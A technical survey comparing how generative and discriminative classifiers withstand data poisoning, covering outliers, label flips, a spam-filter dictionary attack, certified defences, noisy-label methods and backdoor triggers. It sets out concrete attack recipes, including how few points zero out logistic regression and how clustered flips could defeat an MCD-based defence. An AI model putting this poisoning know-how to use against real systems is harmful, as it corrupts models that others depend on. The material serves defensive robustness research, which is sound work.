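Logistic regression almost ignores extreme points with correct labels. LDA is sensitive to them because its direction is that of a least-squares fit, which has to pass close to any very distant point. In the example, a single correctly labelled point at (t, t), for a large t, tilts LDA's boundary by up to 45 degrees and raises its error rate to 24%, but leaves logistic regression's boundary where it was.

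Statisticians describe such effects with an influence function, the rate at which a result changes when a small share ε of the data moves to a given point. Croux and Dehon (2001) derived influence functions for the classification error of a robust form of linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Joossens (2006), in *Robust Discriminant Analysis*, extended the approach to logistic regression in work with Croux and Haesbroeck. On Gaussian data the first-order effect on the error rate is zero, because the clean classifier is already optimal and a slight shift in its boundary barely changes the error. The added error grows with ε², so doubling a small amount of poison roughly quadruples it. For ordinary logistic regression, a point that is both outlying and misclassified can make this second-order effect arbitrarily large. Joossens found that the influence on classical LDA's error rate is also unbounded.

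### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. For the sample mean it is 1/n, which tends to zero as the dataset grows, because moving a single point far enough can shift the mean by any amount. The median has a breakdown point of about one half. LDA uses sample means and a covariance matrix estimated from squared deviations, so its breakdown point also tends to zero.

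Added outliers make logistic regression fail in another way, by driving all its slopes to zero, so that every input gets the same predicted probability. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proved that they can never drive the coefficients to infinity if the clean classes overlap. With d features, 2d added points are enough to bring the slopes to zero. On each axis, the attacker places two points with opposite labels at the same distant spot. If the boundary lies far from one of these pairs, the model gets one of the two points badly wrong. If it passes close to all of them, it lies far from the clean data and puts both classes on the same side. Either way, the loss is very large unless the slopes are close to zero. With ten features and 10,000 examples, the attack takes 20 points, or 0.2% of the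 data.

In a small dataset, a single mislabelled point can greatly reduce accuracy. Croux and colleagues added one mislabelled outlier to 39 medical observations and moved it steadily further out. The accuracy of logistic regression fell to nearly 50%. They largely removed the outlier's effect by dropping distant points before fitting the model, measuring distance with the minimum covariance determinant estimator, a robust estimate of the data's centre and spread. This method requires a description of how the inputs are distributed, which ordinary logistic regression does not need.

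Joossens also compared LDA and logistic regression under the same poisoning. Each training set had 200 clean examples with three features, plus ten outliers labelled as one class but placed on the other class's side. The table gives average error rates over 1,000 training sets.

| Clean data | Method | No outliers | Moderate outliers | Extreme outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, classes close together | LDA | 31.5% | 36.6% | 49.0% |
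| | Logistic regression | 31.5% | 36.6% | 49.4% |
| Gaussian, classes far apart | LDA | 6.9% | 19.8% | 36.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 7.0% | 19.8% | 36.0% |
| Skewed (log-normal) | LDA | 25.5% | 31.8% | 43.7% |
| | Logistic regression | 17.3% | 28.9% | 43.1% |

LDA and logistic regression performed almost equally well on Gaussian data. On skewed data without outliers, logistic regression did much better because LDA's Gaussian assumption is false, but extreme outliers removed most of that advantage. Robust estimation made far more difference than the choice between the two methods. With extreme outliers and the classes close together, the error rates were 31.9% for robust LDA and 31.6% for robust logistic regression. With moderate outliers, these rates rose to 35.3% and 34.6%, because the points were not extreme enough for the estimators to discard.

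In this experiment, the attacker controls inputs as well as labels, so the attack is stronger than label flipping. The experiment is still the clearest direct comparison on mislabelled outliers, and it shows no advantage for the generative method.

### Poisoning a spam filter

LDA's sensitivity to correctly labelled outliers has a counterpart in spam filtering. The attack on SpamBayes, in which spam full of ordinary words makes legitimate mail look suspicious, involves no false labels at all. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, measured its effect in 2008. SpamBayes gives each word w the score

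score(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h the share of legitimate ones. It then smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones with a statistical test that, like naive Bayes, treats words as independent.

Because each word has its own score, adding a word to an attack email never weakens the effect of the others. The best attack email therefore contains every word that might appear in legitimate mail. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 1% of the legitimate messages and in no spam. After 101 attack emails, the word occurs in 2% of spam, and its score before smoothing rises from 0 to 0.66. For a word found in only 0.1% of legitimate mail, the score rises to 0.95.

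Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on a training set of this size. Attack emails containing the 90,000 most common words from online newsgroups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training messages. But the emails were so long that, at 2% of the training messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset. A more focused attack is meant to block one message, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases.

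Logistic regression would probably withstand the long emails better. Raising each of 90,000 word weights by 0.001 adds 90 to the score of an attack email but only 0.2 to that of a legitimate 200-word message. The model then gives the attack email a spam probability near 1, and the email stops affecting the fit. This is an inference from the gradient, since Nelson and colleagues tested no discriminative filter. An attack designed for logistic regression might do much more harm.

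They also tried a defence that measures how adding each new message to a small training sample changes the filter's performance, and rejects messages that clearly worsen it. In a preliminary test it caught all the dictionary emails without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack because the harm from that attack appears only on a message that has not yet arrived.

### Searching for harmful flips, and relabelling

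Discriminative classifiers are also vulnerable to chosen flips. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an attack on a linear classifier with the hinge loss. The attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retraining the classifier and measuring its loss on separate data each time, then keeps the flip that raises the loss most and repeats the process. With 20% of labels flipped in training sets of 100 examples, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on spam.

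Their defence, label sanitisation, relabels each training example with the majority label of its nearest neighbours if the majority is large enough. With 20% of labels flipped, this restored roughly the clean error rate on two of the datasets and came close on the digits. It slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The defender needs a small set of trusted examples to choose the number of neighbours.

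The attack did not account for the defence, and a different choice of flips could evade it. In the two-class example at the start of this section, every class 1 point above 1.28 on the second axis has a false label. Most neighbours of a flipped point therefore have the same false label, so sanitisation would correct few of the flips. Paudice and colleagues expect that countering coordinated poisoned points will require more advanced techniques.

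The method cleans the labels before training starts, so where it works, it should help both discriminative classifiers and generative ones such as LDA and naive Bayes.

### Guarantees against label flips

A certified defence gives a prediction together with a number r, and guarantees that no change to r or fewer training labels could have altered that prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such guarantees by adding label noise on purpose. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and repeating this for every possible pattern of flips. The final prediction is the majority vote, weighted by how likely each pattern is. An attacker who changes a few labels only slightly changes these probabilities, so a large majority cannot be overturned. For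 two classes, if a share p of the vote goes to the winner, the prediction is safe against

r ≤ log[4p(1 − p)] / (2(1 − 2q) log[q / (1 − q)])

flips. With q = 0.4 and 99% of the vote, the guarantee covers 19 flips. With q = 0.1 and the same vote, it covers none, because an attacker's flips then stand out more against the noise.

Training a classifier for every pattern of flips is impossible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used least squares on fixed features. This makes the prediction a weighted sum of the training labels, and a formula can bound the vote without sampling. On 1,800 images of dogs and fish, they compared this classifier with a standard network in which only the last layer was trained, which amounts to logistic regression on the network's features. At most 23 flips, chosen separately for each test image, were enough to change the standard model's prediction on more than 99% of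 the test images. The least-squares classifier's prediction was correct and provably unaffected by 23 flips on 81.3% of them.

Guarantees were weaker on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images. Half of the test predictions were correct and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. A self-supervised network had learned the features from images alone, so false labels could not corrupt them.

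Least squares with two classes gives the same direction as LDA, so the result does not favour discriminative training. The comparison with logistic regression changes the loss, the penalty and the smoothing together, so the protection cannot be attributed to any one of them.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the robustness of a given dataset rather than building a more robust classifier. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives a chosen test point the attacker's label. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP.

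The proof turns vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover is the task of picking as few nodes of a network as possible so that every link touches at least one of them. The proof uses a negative training point for each node and a positive one for each link. The features are arranged so that once the test point becomes negative, a link's point can stay positive only if the point for at least one of its two nodes changes label. The attack with the fewest label flips therefore corresponds to the smallest cover.

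Gupta and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds instead, on 15 datasets. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels to nearly a third. In one case, relabelling two of about 1,400 handwritten digits was enough for some linear classifier to classify a particular 0 as a 4, though a developer may train a different classifier. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels their method had selected and retrained, the test point received the attacker's label 17% of the time on average for these digits, compared with 99% for a set of film reviews.

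The hardness result covers the whole family of linear classifiers, which includes both LDA and logistic regression, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't apply to every training method. For least squares with a fixed penalty, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so sorting the labels by weight gives the exact number of flips needed to change it.

### Comparisons of standard models

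Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar (2022), in *Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms*, tested six algorithms under the same label flips, including Gaussian naive Bayes, which is generative, and logistic regression, which is discriminative. They used spam, botnet, malware and cancer data. Some flips were random, and others selected examples by distance. Some algorithms held up better than others on almost all the datasets, but in general an algorithm's behaviour depended heavily on the data. These results give little support for a general rule in favour of either kind of classifier.

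In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on 8,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They did not include a generative classifier. They flipped labels at random, so their results show how careless annotation affects these models and probably understate the damage a deliberate attacker could do.

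| Model | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 20% flipped | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

The random forest lost less than one percentage point, although random forests were among the worst methods under heavy noise in Le Baher and colleagues' benchmark. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. With ten classes, a 20% flip rate leaves 80% of each class correctly labelled and spreads the errors over nine other labels, so the correct label easily wins a vote among similar examples.

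Despite this stability, the random forest was vulnerable to backdoors. Khan and Abusaqer also added a small white square to images from classes other than 0 and relabelled them as class 0. At their lowest poisoning rate, 5%, roughly a third of the examples labelled 0 were poisoned. The attack success rate was at least 96.7% for every model and 100% for the random forest on MNIST, while clean accuracy barely changed.

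## Label noise in deep networks and generative classifiers built on their features

Unlike a linear classifier, which takes its features as given, a deep network learns its features from the labels. It also has enough parameters to memorise individual mistakes, so false labels can damage both the features and the final decision. In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) trained DenseNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.1% accuracy with clean labels and 55.4% when 60% of the labels were wrong. Keeping the damaged network and replacing only its last layer with a generative classifier raised accuracy to 75.5%, though most of that gain came from techniques other than the generative form.

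### Replacing the last layer

The last layer of such a network, called softmax, is multi-class logistic regression on the features f(x) that the earlier layers compute. Lee and colleagues plotted the features of a network trained with 20% wrong labels. Correctly labelled images of a class formed a cluster, and the mislabelled ones lay scattered outside it like outliers. This suggested that the features were still useful and that an estimator that ignores outliers could find the right class means. Their Robust Generative classifier works as follows:

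1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels.
2. Pass the training images through it and record f(x) for each one.
3. For each label k, find the most compact group that contains slightly more than half of the examples with that label, and compute its mean μₖ and its covariance.
4. Average the covariances into one shared matrix C.
5. Give a new image the class with the highest LDA score, μₖᵀC⁻¹f(x) − ½μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ, which treats all classes as equally common.

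Step 3 uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). Out of n examples with d features each, the MCD keeps the

h = ⌊(n + d + 1)/2⌋

examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a measure of the volume they occupy. Its breakdown point is close to one half. Finding the best subset exactly is NP-hard, so Lee and colleagues start from a random subset and compute its mean and covariance. They then measure how far every example lies from that mean, relative to the covariance, and keep the h closest. They do this twice, since further rounds brought no significant improvement.

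The ensemble version fits a separate classifier to the features of each of several layers and takes a weighted combination of their predicted probabilities. To choose the weights, it takes 1,000 held-out images, which also have noisy labels, and uses only the 500 closest to the estimated class means.

### Where the gain comes from

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for DenseNet and ResNet-34, another common image network, when the label errors are spread evenly over the other classes.

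| Classifier on the same network | DenseNet, 40% wrong | DenseNet, 60% wrong | ResNet, 40% wrong | ResNet, 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72.3% | 55.4% | 62.0% | 40.0% |
| Gaussian, plain estimates | 76.8% | 60.1% | 65.9% | 42.8% |
| Gaussian, MCD | 80.3% | 67.7% | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| Gaussian, plain estimates, ensemble | 81.3% | 69.8% | 68.6% | 46.5% |
| Gaussian, MCD, ensemble | 81.8% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 54.6% |

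At 60% label noise, replacing softmax with a plain Gaussian classifier adds 4.7 points on DenseNet and 2.8 on ResNet. Using the MCD adds another 7.5 and 2.1 points, and the ensemble adds a further 7.8 and 9.7. Switching to a generative classifier alone therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total gain on DenseNet and a fifth on ResNet. An ensemble with plain estimates also does better than the MCD on a single layer.

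Even the gain from the plain Gaussian classifier may not come from modelling the inputs. LDA and softmax both draw linear boundaries between classes, but the softmax weights were trained together with the features for 120 passes through the data, which gave them time to adapt to individual false labels. LDA only computes averages after training. Lee and colleagues did not refit a discriminative classifier, such as heavily penalised logistic regression, to the same frozen features, nor did they combine softmax classifiers from several layers. Both controls would take little compute, and without them it is hard to say how much of the improvement needs a generative model.

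A centroid classifier on the frozen features did worse than LDA. Clustering the features and giving each cluster the majority label of its members reached 41.8% on ResNet at 60% noise, between softmax and LDA.

The results also depend heavily on how the network is trained. With ResNet-44 and another paper's training setup, softmax reached 62.5% accuracy at 60% noise and the Robust Generative classifier reached 67.5%. When the network had already been trained with a method designed for noisy labels, the generative layer sometimes added almost nothing. On CIFAR-10 with 45% of labels flipped to one particular class, it raised accuracy from 71.2% to 71.3%. On CIFAR-100, adding it to the same training method raised accuracy from 33.3% to 43.2%.

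### When mislabelled examples are not outliers

Lee and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Suppose that the correctly labelled features of a class have mean μ and covariance σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and that the mislabelled ones are centred at the origin with covariance τ²I. A subset in which a share q of the examples is mislabelled then has a covariance matrix with determinant

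s^(d−1) · (s + q(1 − q)‖μ‖²), where s = (1 − q)σ² + qτ²

If the mislabelled features are more widely scattered than the correct ones (τ² > σ²), this is smallest at q = 0, so the MCD selects a subset without errors if one exists. Such a subset exists only if at least h examples are correctly labelled, so errors must be a minority of each labelled class. According to the theorem, the MCD's class means then converge to the true ones, whereas plain averages stay biased however much data there is.

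The proof treats each subset as a random sample from a mixture, but the MCD picks examples because they lie close together, so the covariance it finds is smaller than σ²I even on clean Gaussian data. The argument gives a reason to expect the method to work but does not prove the theorem's exact limits.

The 60% result also falls outside the theorem. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and this ResNet has 512 features, so h, the number of images selected per class, is 2,756. With 60% noise, only about 2,000 images under each label are correctly labeled, so at least about 756 of the selected images must be mislabeled. Selection could still cut the share of mislabeled images from 60% to as little as 27%.

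An attacker can break the majority condition with less than 60% noise by aiming every label flip at one class. About 4,500 flips, or 9% of the training set, are enough if each one either adds a false example to that class or removes a correct one.

The scatter condition may be even easier to violate, because the factor s appears d − 1 times in the determinant and the distance between the two centres appears only once. Suppose 40% of the examples under a label are false, and the attacker has picked images so similar that their features vary slightly less than those of the correct examples, with τ² = 0.9σ². A subset that includes all the false examples then has a smaller determinant than a clean one, unless the two centres lie about 500 million standard deviations apart. The approximate algorithm has the same bias, since it sums distances over all 512 features and so favours the tighter group.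 The MCD would then discard correct examples and keep the attacker's. The effect should be weaker with real features, which vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind.

The experiments also covered label errors less scattered than uniform noise. In one, all mislabeled examples from a class received the same wrong label, so the false examples under a label resembled each other. With 40% of labels flipped this way, the full method raised DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.3% to 86.4%, but ResNet's only from 58.1% to 61.6%.

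In another experiment, weak classifiers supplied the labels, so the errors fell on images that are easy to confuse, such as cats and dogs. Between 32% and 38% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The method gained only 1 to 2 points over softmax, compared with 9.5 points on the same network with 40% uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, it gained 2.4 and 2.6 points with labels from two of the weak classifiers and 10.4 with labels from the third. An attacker who doesn't want the mislabeled examples to look like outliers would probably choose errors like these.

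The features are also vulnerable because the network learned them from the same false labels. If it memorises an image with a flipped label, it can move that image's features into the cluster of the false class, where no outlier test will find it. Classifiers built on the layer just before softmax lost accuracy sharply as noise increased, while those built on earlier layers were more stable. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to early layers having fewer features, which raises the MCD's breakdown point. Earlier research had also found that early layers end up similar whether the labels are clean or noisy. The stability of these layers helps to explain why the ensemble contributes so much. Features learned without labels avoid the problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues use such features in their certified defence, and some detectors fit density models to them.

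### Whether the class causes the input

Another argument for generative training depends on how the data were produced. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) distinguishes tasks in which the input causes the label from tasks in which the label causes the input. Handwritten digits are an example of the second kind, because a person decides to write a 7 and that intention produces the image. The paper assumes that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. If x causes y, the mechanism is p(y | x), and knowing p(x) better does not help to estimate it. If y causes x, the mechanism is p(x | y), and its structure shows up in the distribution of inputs, for instance as one cluster per class. According to the paper, it is then generally better to model p(x | y) first and apply Bayes' rule afterward.

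The argument concerns unlabelled data, but it extends to false labels because flipping a label leaves the input intact. Ideally, the inputs alone would determine the clusters and the labels would only name them. An attacker who could only flip labels would then have to flip more than half of those in a cluster to change its name. In the two-class example, flipping 21% was enough against the centroid classifier.

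Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' results, using their own judgement to sort datasets by whether the inputs caused the target or the target caused the inputs. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven regression datasets where the target caused the inputs, but usually made little difference in the nine where the inputs caused the target. Their evidence for classification is thinner, because the inputs caused the target in only one of the eight datasets in one collection and three of the 26 in another. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

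Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, applied the idea to label noise that depends on the input. Their model, CausalNL, treats the true class y as hidden. It generates the image x from y and a hidden variable z, which stands for things like lighting and viewpoint, and then generates the noisy label ỹ from y and x:

p(x, ỹ) = Σ_y ∫ p(z) p(y) p(x | y, z) p(ỹ | y, x) dz

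On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents with 45% label noise, CausalNL recovered the two classes where two discriminative methods failed. But a model can learn from the inputs only that there are two groups, not which class each one is. To match groups to classes, Yao and colleagues rely on co-teaching, in which two networks each select low-loss examples for the other to learn from. Under random noise, such examples usually have correct labels, but an attacker could look for label flips that also have low loss. CausalNL classifies new images with a network that computes y directly from x, so it is discriminative at test time, and its generative part only guides training.

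The direction of causation between image and label is often unclear. Yao and colleagues hold that in CIFAR the class causes the image, and that the annotator's label is a separate, later variable. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) instead assumes that part of the image causes the true label. *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Noisy-Label Learning via Direction-Agnostic EM Formulation* (2023) argues that methods built around one fixed direction may adapt poorly to datasets with the opposite direction. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such datasets exist.

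Even when the class causes the input, the benefit isn't guaranteed. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes only that p(x) "may" share information with p(y | x). Discriminative classifiers can also use that information by learning their features from unlabelled images. A standard generative classifier does not exploit it as CausalNL does, because it treats every label as correct instead of modelling the true class as a hidden variable.

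### Diffusion classifiers trained on false labels

A diffusion classifier trained in the usual way on symmetric noise learns the distribution of images under each noisy label. With K equally common classes and flip rate r, this is

p(x | ỹ = k) = (1 − r) p(x | k) + [r / (K − 1)] Σ p(x | j)

where the sum runs over the other classes j. If only one class could have produced the image, the label of that class still gets the highest value as long as r is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% with ten classes. An exact model of p(ỹ | x) has the same tolerance, so neither approach has an advantage with perfect estimates.

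The margin, though, becomes small. No matter how clearly an image shows a cat, its log-probability under "cat" can exceed that under any other label by at most log[(1 − r)(K − 1)/r], which is 2.6 for ten classes and 40% noise. A diffusion classifier must calculate that difference from two estimates that each cover all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, so small errors in the model could easily obscure it.

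Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained diffusion models and ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same rates of label error. They tested the diffusion models by generating images for each label and having a separate classifier check whether the images matched, rather than by using the diffusion models to classify. They call the decline in matches catastrophic, but even a model that reproduced the noisy data perfectly should generate some wrong images, because when half the labels are wrong, half the training images labelled "cat" are not cats. The third column shows what such a model would score, given that 94.1% of images matched after training on clean labels.

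| Wrong labels | Generated images that match | Expected from a faithful model | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| 9% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 95.1% |
| 23% | 69.9% | 72.4% | 90.2% |
| 33% | 57.9% | 62.7% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 47.0% | 85.4% |

We would expect most of the decline from a model that has learned its training data well. The decline is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the model would classify, since a classifier only needs the correct label to score highest. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) tests up to 80% label noise on CIFAR, but it too evaluates generated images.

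Peng and Jin also found that a discriminative network can tolerate a lot of random label noise when it has enough data. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, a vision transformer scored 73.8% with clean labels and 74.8% with half of them wrong. They attribute the slight rise to extra computation, because they trained longer on the noisy labels so that each model saw the same amount of correctly labelled data.

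In *DELTA*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested classification with 40% of the labels flipped, comparing diffusion classifiers with Wide-ResNet, a discriminative network with about the same number of parameters. They tested both symmetric noise and asymmetric noise, in which all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, that label is usually a similar class, such as dog for cat.

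| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, asymmetric | Fashion-MNIST, symmetric | Fashion-MNIST, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, standard loss | 67.2% | 77.0% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| Wide-ResNet, early-learning regularisation | 85.7% | 81.3% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Diffusion, simpler version | 80.2% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 85.4% |
| Diffusion, DELTA | 88.6% | 88.8% | 93.4% | 93.2% |

The simpler diffusion classifier beats the standard Wide-ResNet in every column, by 13 points in the first. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generative training, because the simpler version learns to remove noise from images but also trains on a classification loss that includes a correction against memorising false labels. The correction generalises early-learning regularisation, a method that holds a network to the predictions it made before it began to memorise errors. Wide-ResNet with early-learning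 regularisation is therefore a fairer comparison, and it is more accurate than the simpler diffusion classifier in three of the four settings. Under noisy labels, the simpler diffusion classifier's accuracy also rose at first and then fell during training, much as one would expect from a model that gradually memorises false labels.

DELTA gets its higher scores by treating the true class as hidden, as CausalNL does. For each noisy image, the network predicts the clean image under every possible class. DELTA averages these predictions, weighted by how likely each class is given the image and its noisy label, and trains the network so that the average matches the original image. The diffusion classifier supplies the weights, so classification and training improve each other. DELTA beat the best of five discriminative methods by 2.1 and 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on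 Fashion-MNIST.

These are the most favourable results for a generative classifier under label noise, and they depend on an explicit model of the labelling errors. DELTA's theory assumes that an error depends only on the image's true class. An attacker who selects individual images to mislabel violates that assumption, and Wu and colleagues list image-dependent errors as a limitation of their theory.

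### Corrupted words instead of corrupted labels

For text, the closest large comparison is by Kasa and colleagues, but they corrupted the inputs and left the labels correct. They deleted random tokens or replaced them with random ones, and recorded how much corruption it took to lower a model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by 10%. The table averages this amount over their nine datasets, and a higher figure means a more robust model.

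| Model | Deletion, 6 layers | Deletion, 12 layers | Replacement, 6 layers | Replacement, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Text diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

Text diffusion was the most robust in three of the table's four columns. Kasa and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which it learns to restore missing tokens. They count it as generative, but it classifies by predicting a hidden label at the end of the text from the words before it, so it computes p(y | x). The label-first autoregressive model, the only one in the table that compares p(x | y) across classes, was less robust than the discriminative encoder in all four columns. Nobody appears to have trained such label-first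 models on flipped labels yet.

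## Whether resistance to shortcuts carries over to backdoors

The best-known modern argument for generative classifiers concerns shortcuts rather than false labels. A network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on has learned a shortcut, and it fails on a cow on a beach. A backdoor trigger resembles a shortcut that an attacker has planted, which suggests an argument in four steps:

1. A backdoor trigger is a shortcut.
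2. Discriminative training can stop learning once a shortcut fits the data.
3. Generative training has to model the whole input, so it cannot stop there.
4. A generative classifier should therefore rely less on the trigger.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li et al.) gives good evidence for the two claims about training, but it includes no poisoning experiments. The weak point is the claim that a trigger is a shortcut.

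### Evidence from five benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained diffusion classifiers on four image datasets and a label-first language model on one text dataset, and compared them with discriminative networks also trained from scratch. In Waterbirds, classifiers must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water. In CelebA, they must recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In CivilComments, they must detect toxic comments, and mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label. The informative score on these three datasets is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group defined by a label and a shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. On Camelyon, classifiers are tested on tissue slides from a hospital that is absent from the training set. On FMoW, they are tested on satellite images from a different period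 than the training images, and the score is accuracy in the worst region.

| Benchmark | Standard training, ordinary accuracy | Standard training, hard test | Best discriminative method, hard test | Generative, ordinary accuracy | Generative, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
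| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on every hard test, but its margin varied widely. On CelebA, it beat a discriminative network trained on equal numbers of each class by only half a point. Its image models were also much larger, with 395 million parameters compared with 26 million for the smallest discriminative network, although larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. Some of its accuracy on Waterbirds came from an image encoder that other researchers had trained on extra data. With a simple encoder fitted to Waterbirds alone, worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%, still nearly twice the discriminative figure.

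Li and colleagues chose their models by ordinary validation accuracy, without using any knowledge of the shortcut. The owner of a poisoned dataset would also have to choose a model without knowledge of the backdoor.

### Whether discriminative training stops early

Like logistic regression, a deep discriminative network learns almost nothing from examples whose labels it already predicts confidently. If a shortcut gives the right answer for most of the training set, the network therefore gets little training signal for learning the features that define the class.

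To check whether generative models keep learning throughout training, Li and colleagues measured the gradient from individual CivilComments examples. Their minority group was toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient quickly vanished, while the minority group's started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients, which grew slightly over time. This supports the claim that generative models keep learning, but the result follows partly from the training objective, because a model can always raise the likelihood of a single example a little further. The measurement also doesn't show what the model continues to learn, which could be spelling or style.

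A second test compared models with the same architecture and number of parameters. A language model trained only to predict the label reached 91.4% ordinary accuracy and 35.7% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Training it to predict the text as well, with the label at the end, changed almost nothing (91.7% and 35.4%). When the label was moved to the start, which makes the model a generative classifier, ordinary accuracy fell to 79.8% and worst-group accuracy rose to 61.4%. The gain in worst-group accuracy therefore came from scoring the text under each label, not from learning the distribution of texts alone.

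The loss of almost 12 points in ordinary accuracy makes this result harder to interpret. Most comments in CivilComments are harmless, and a classifier that calls every comment harmless would probably score about 89%. A classifier with a lower threshold for flagging comments catches more of the toxic ones in every group but misclassifies more of the harmless ones, so some of the gain in worst-group accuracy could come from a lower threshold. Li and colleagues also plot many training runs, and report that the generative models do better on the worst group than discriminative models of equal ordinary accuracy. But a discriminative model that is less accurate because of its training settings doesn't show how an accurate one would perform with a lower threshold.

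### What LDA rewards

Li and colleagues explain their results with a small Gaussian example. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input has three kinds of feature:

- a core feature, drawn from a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ;
- a spurious feature, equal to yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest;
- 1,024 noise features that carry no information about y.

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly. In this setting, LDA and logistic regression had similar ordinary accuracy, but LDA did far better on the minority examples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. LDA gave that feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it. With σ = 0.6, however, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples.

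LDA's weights with unlimited data show why. The features are independent within each class, so each weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. The core feature gets 2/σ² and contributes that much to the log-odds of a typical example, or 89 for σ = 0.15 and 5.6 for σ = 0.6. The spurious feature has class means ±0.8B and variance 0.36B², so its weight is

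1.6B / 0.36B² = 4.4/B

and it contributes ±4.4 whatever the value of B. That is negligible next to 89 but not next to 5.6.

The two-valued feature should contribute log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, but LDA doubles this because it treats the feature as Gaussian. With σ = 0.6, LDA classifies 63% of minority examples correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses the correct probabilities. Logistic regression approaches the 84% as data accumulate.

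Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers favour "consistently predictive features", those that vary little within a class. They also varied B and the variance of the noise features, using 32 training examples. LDA tended to do better than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples when the noise features varied widely, because logistic regression overfitted to them, and worse on both when they varied little. In between, logistic regression did better on ordinary examples and LDA on minority ones.

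### Contrary results from 2026

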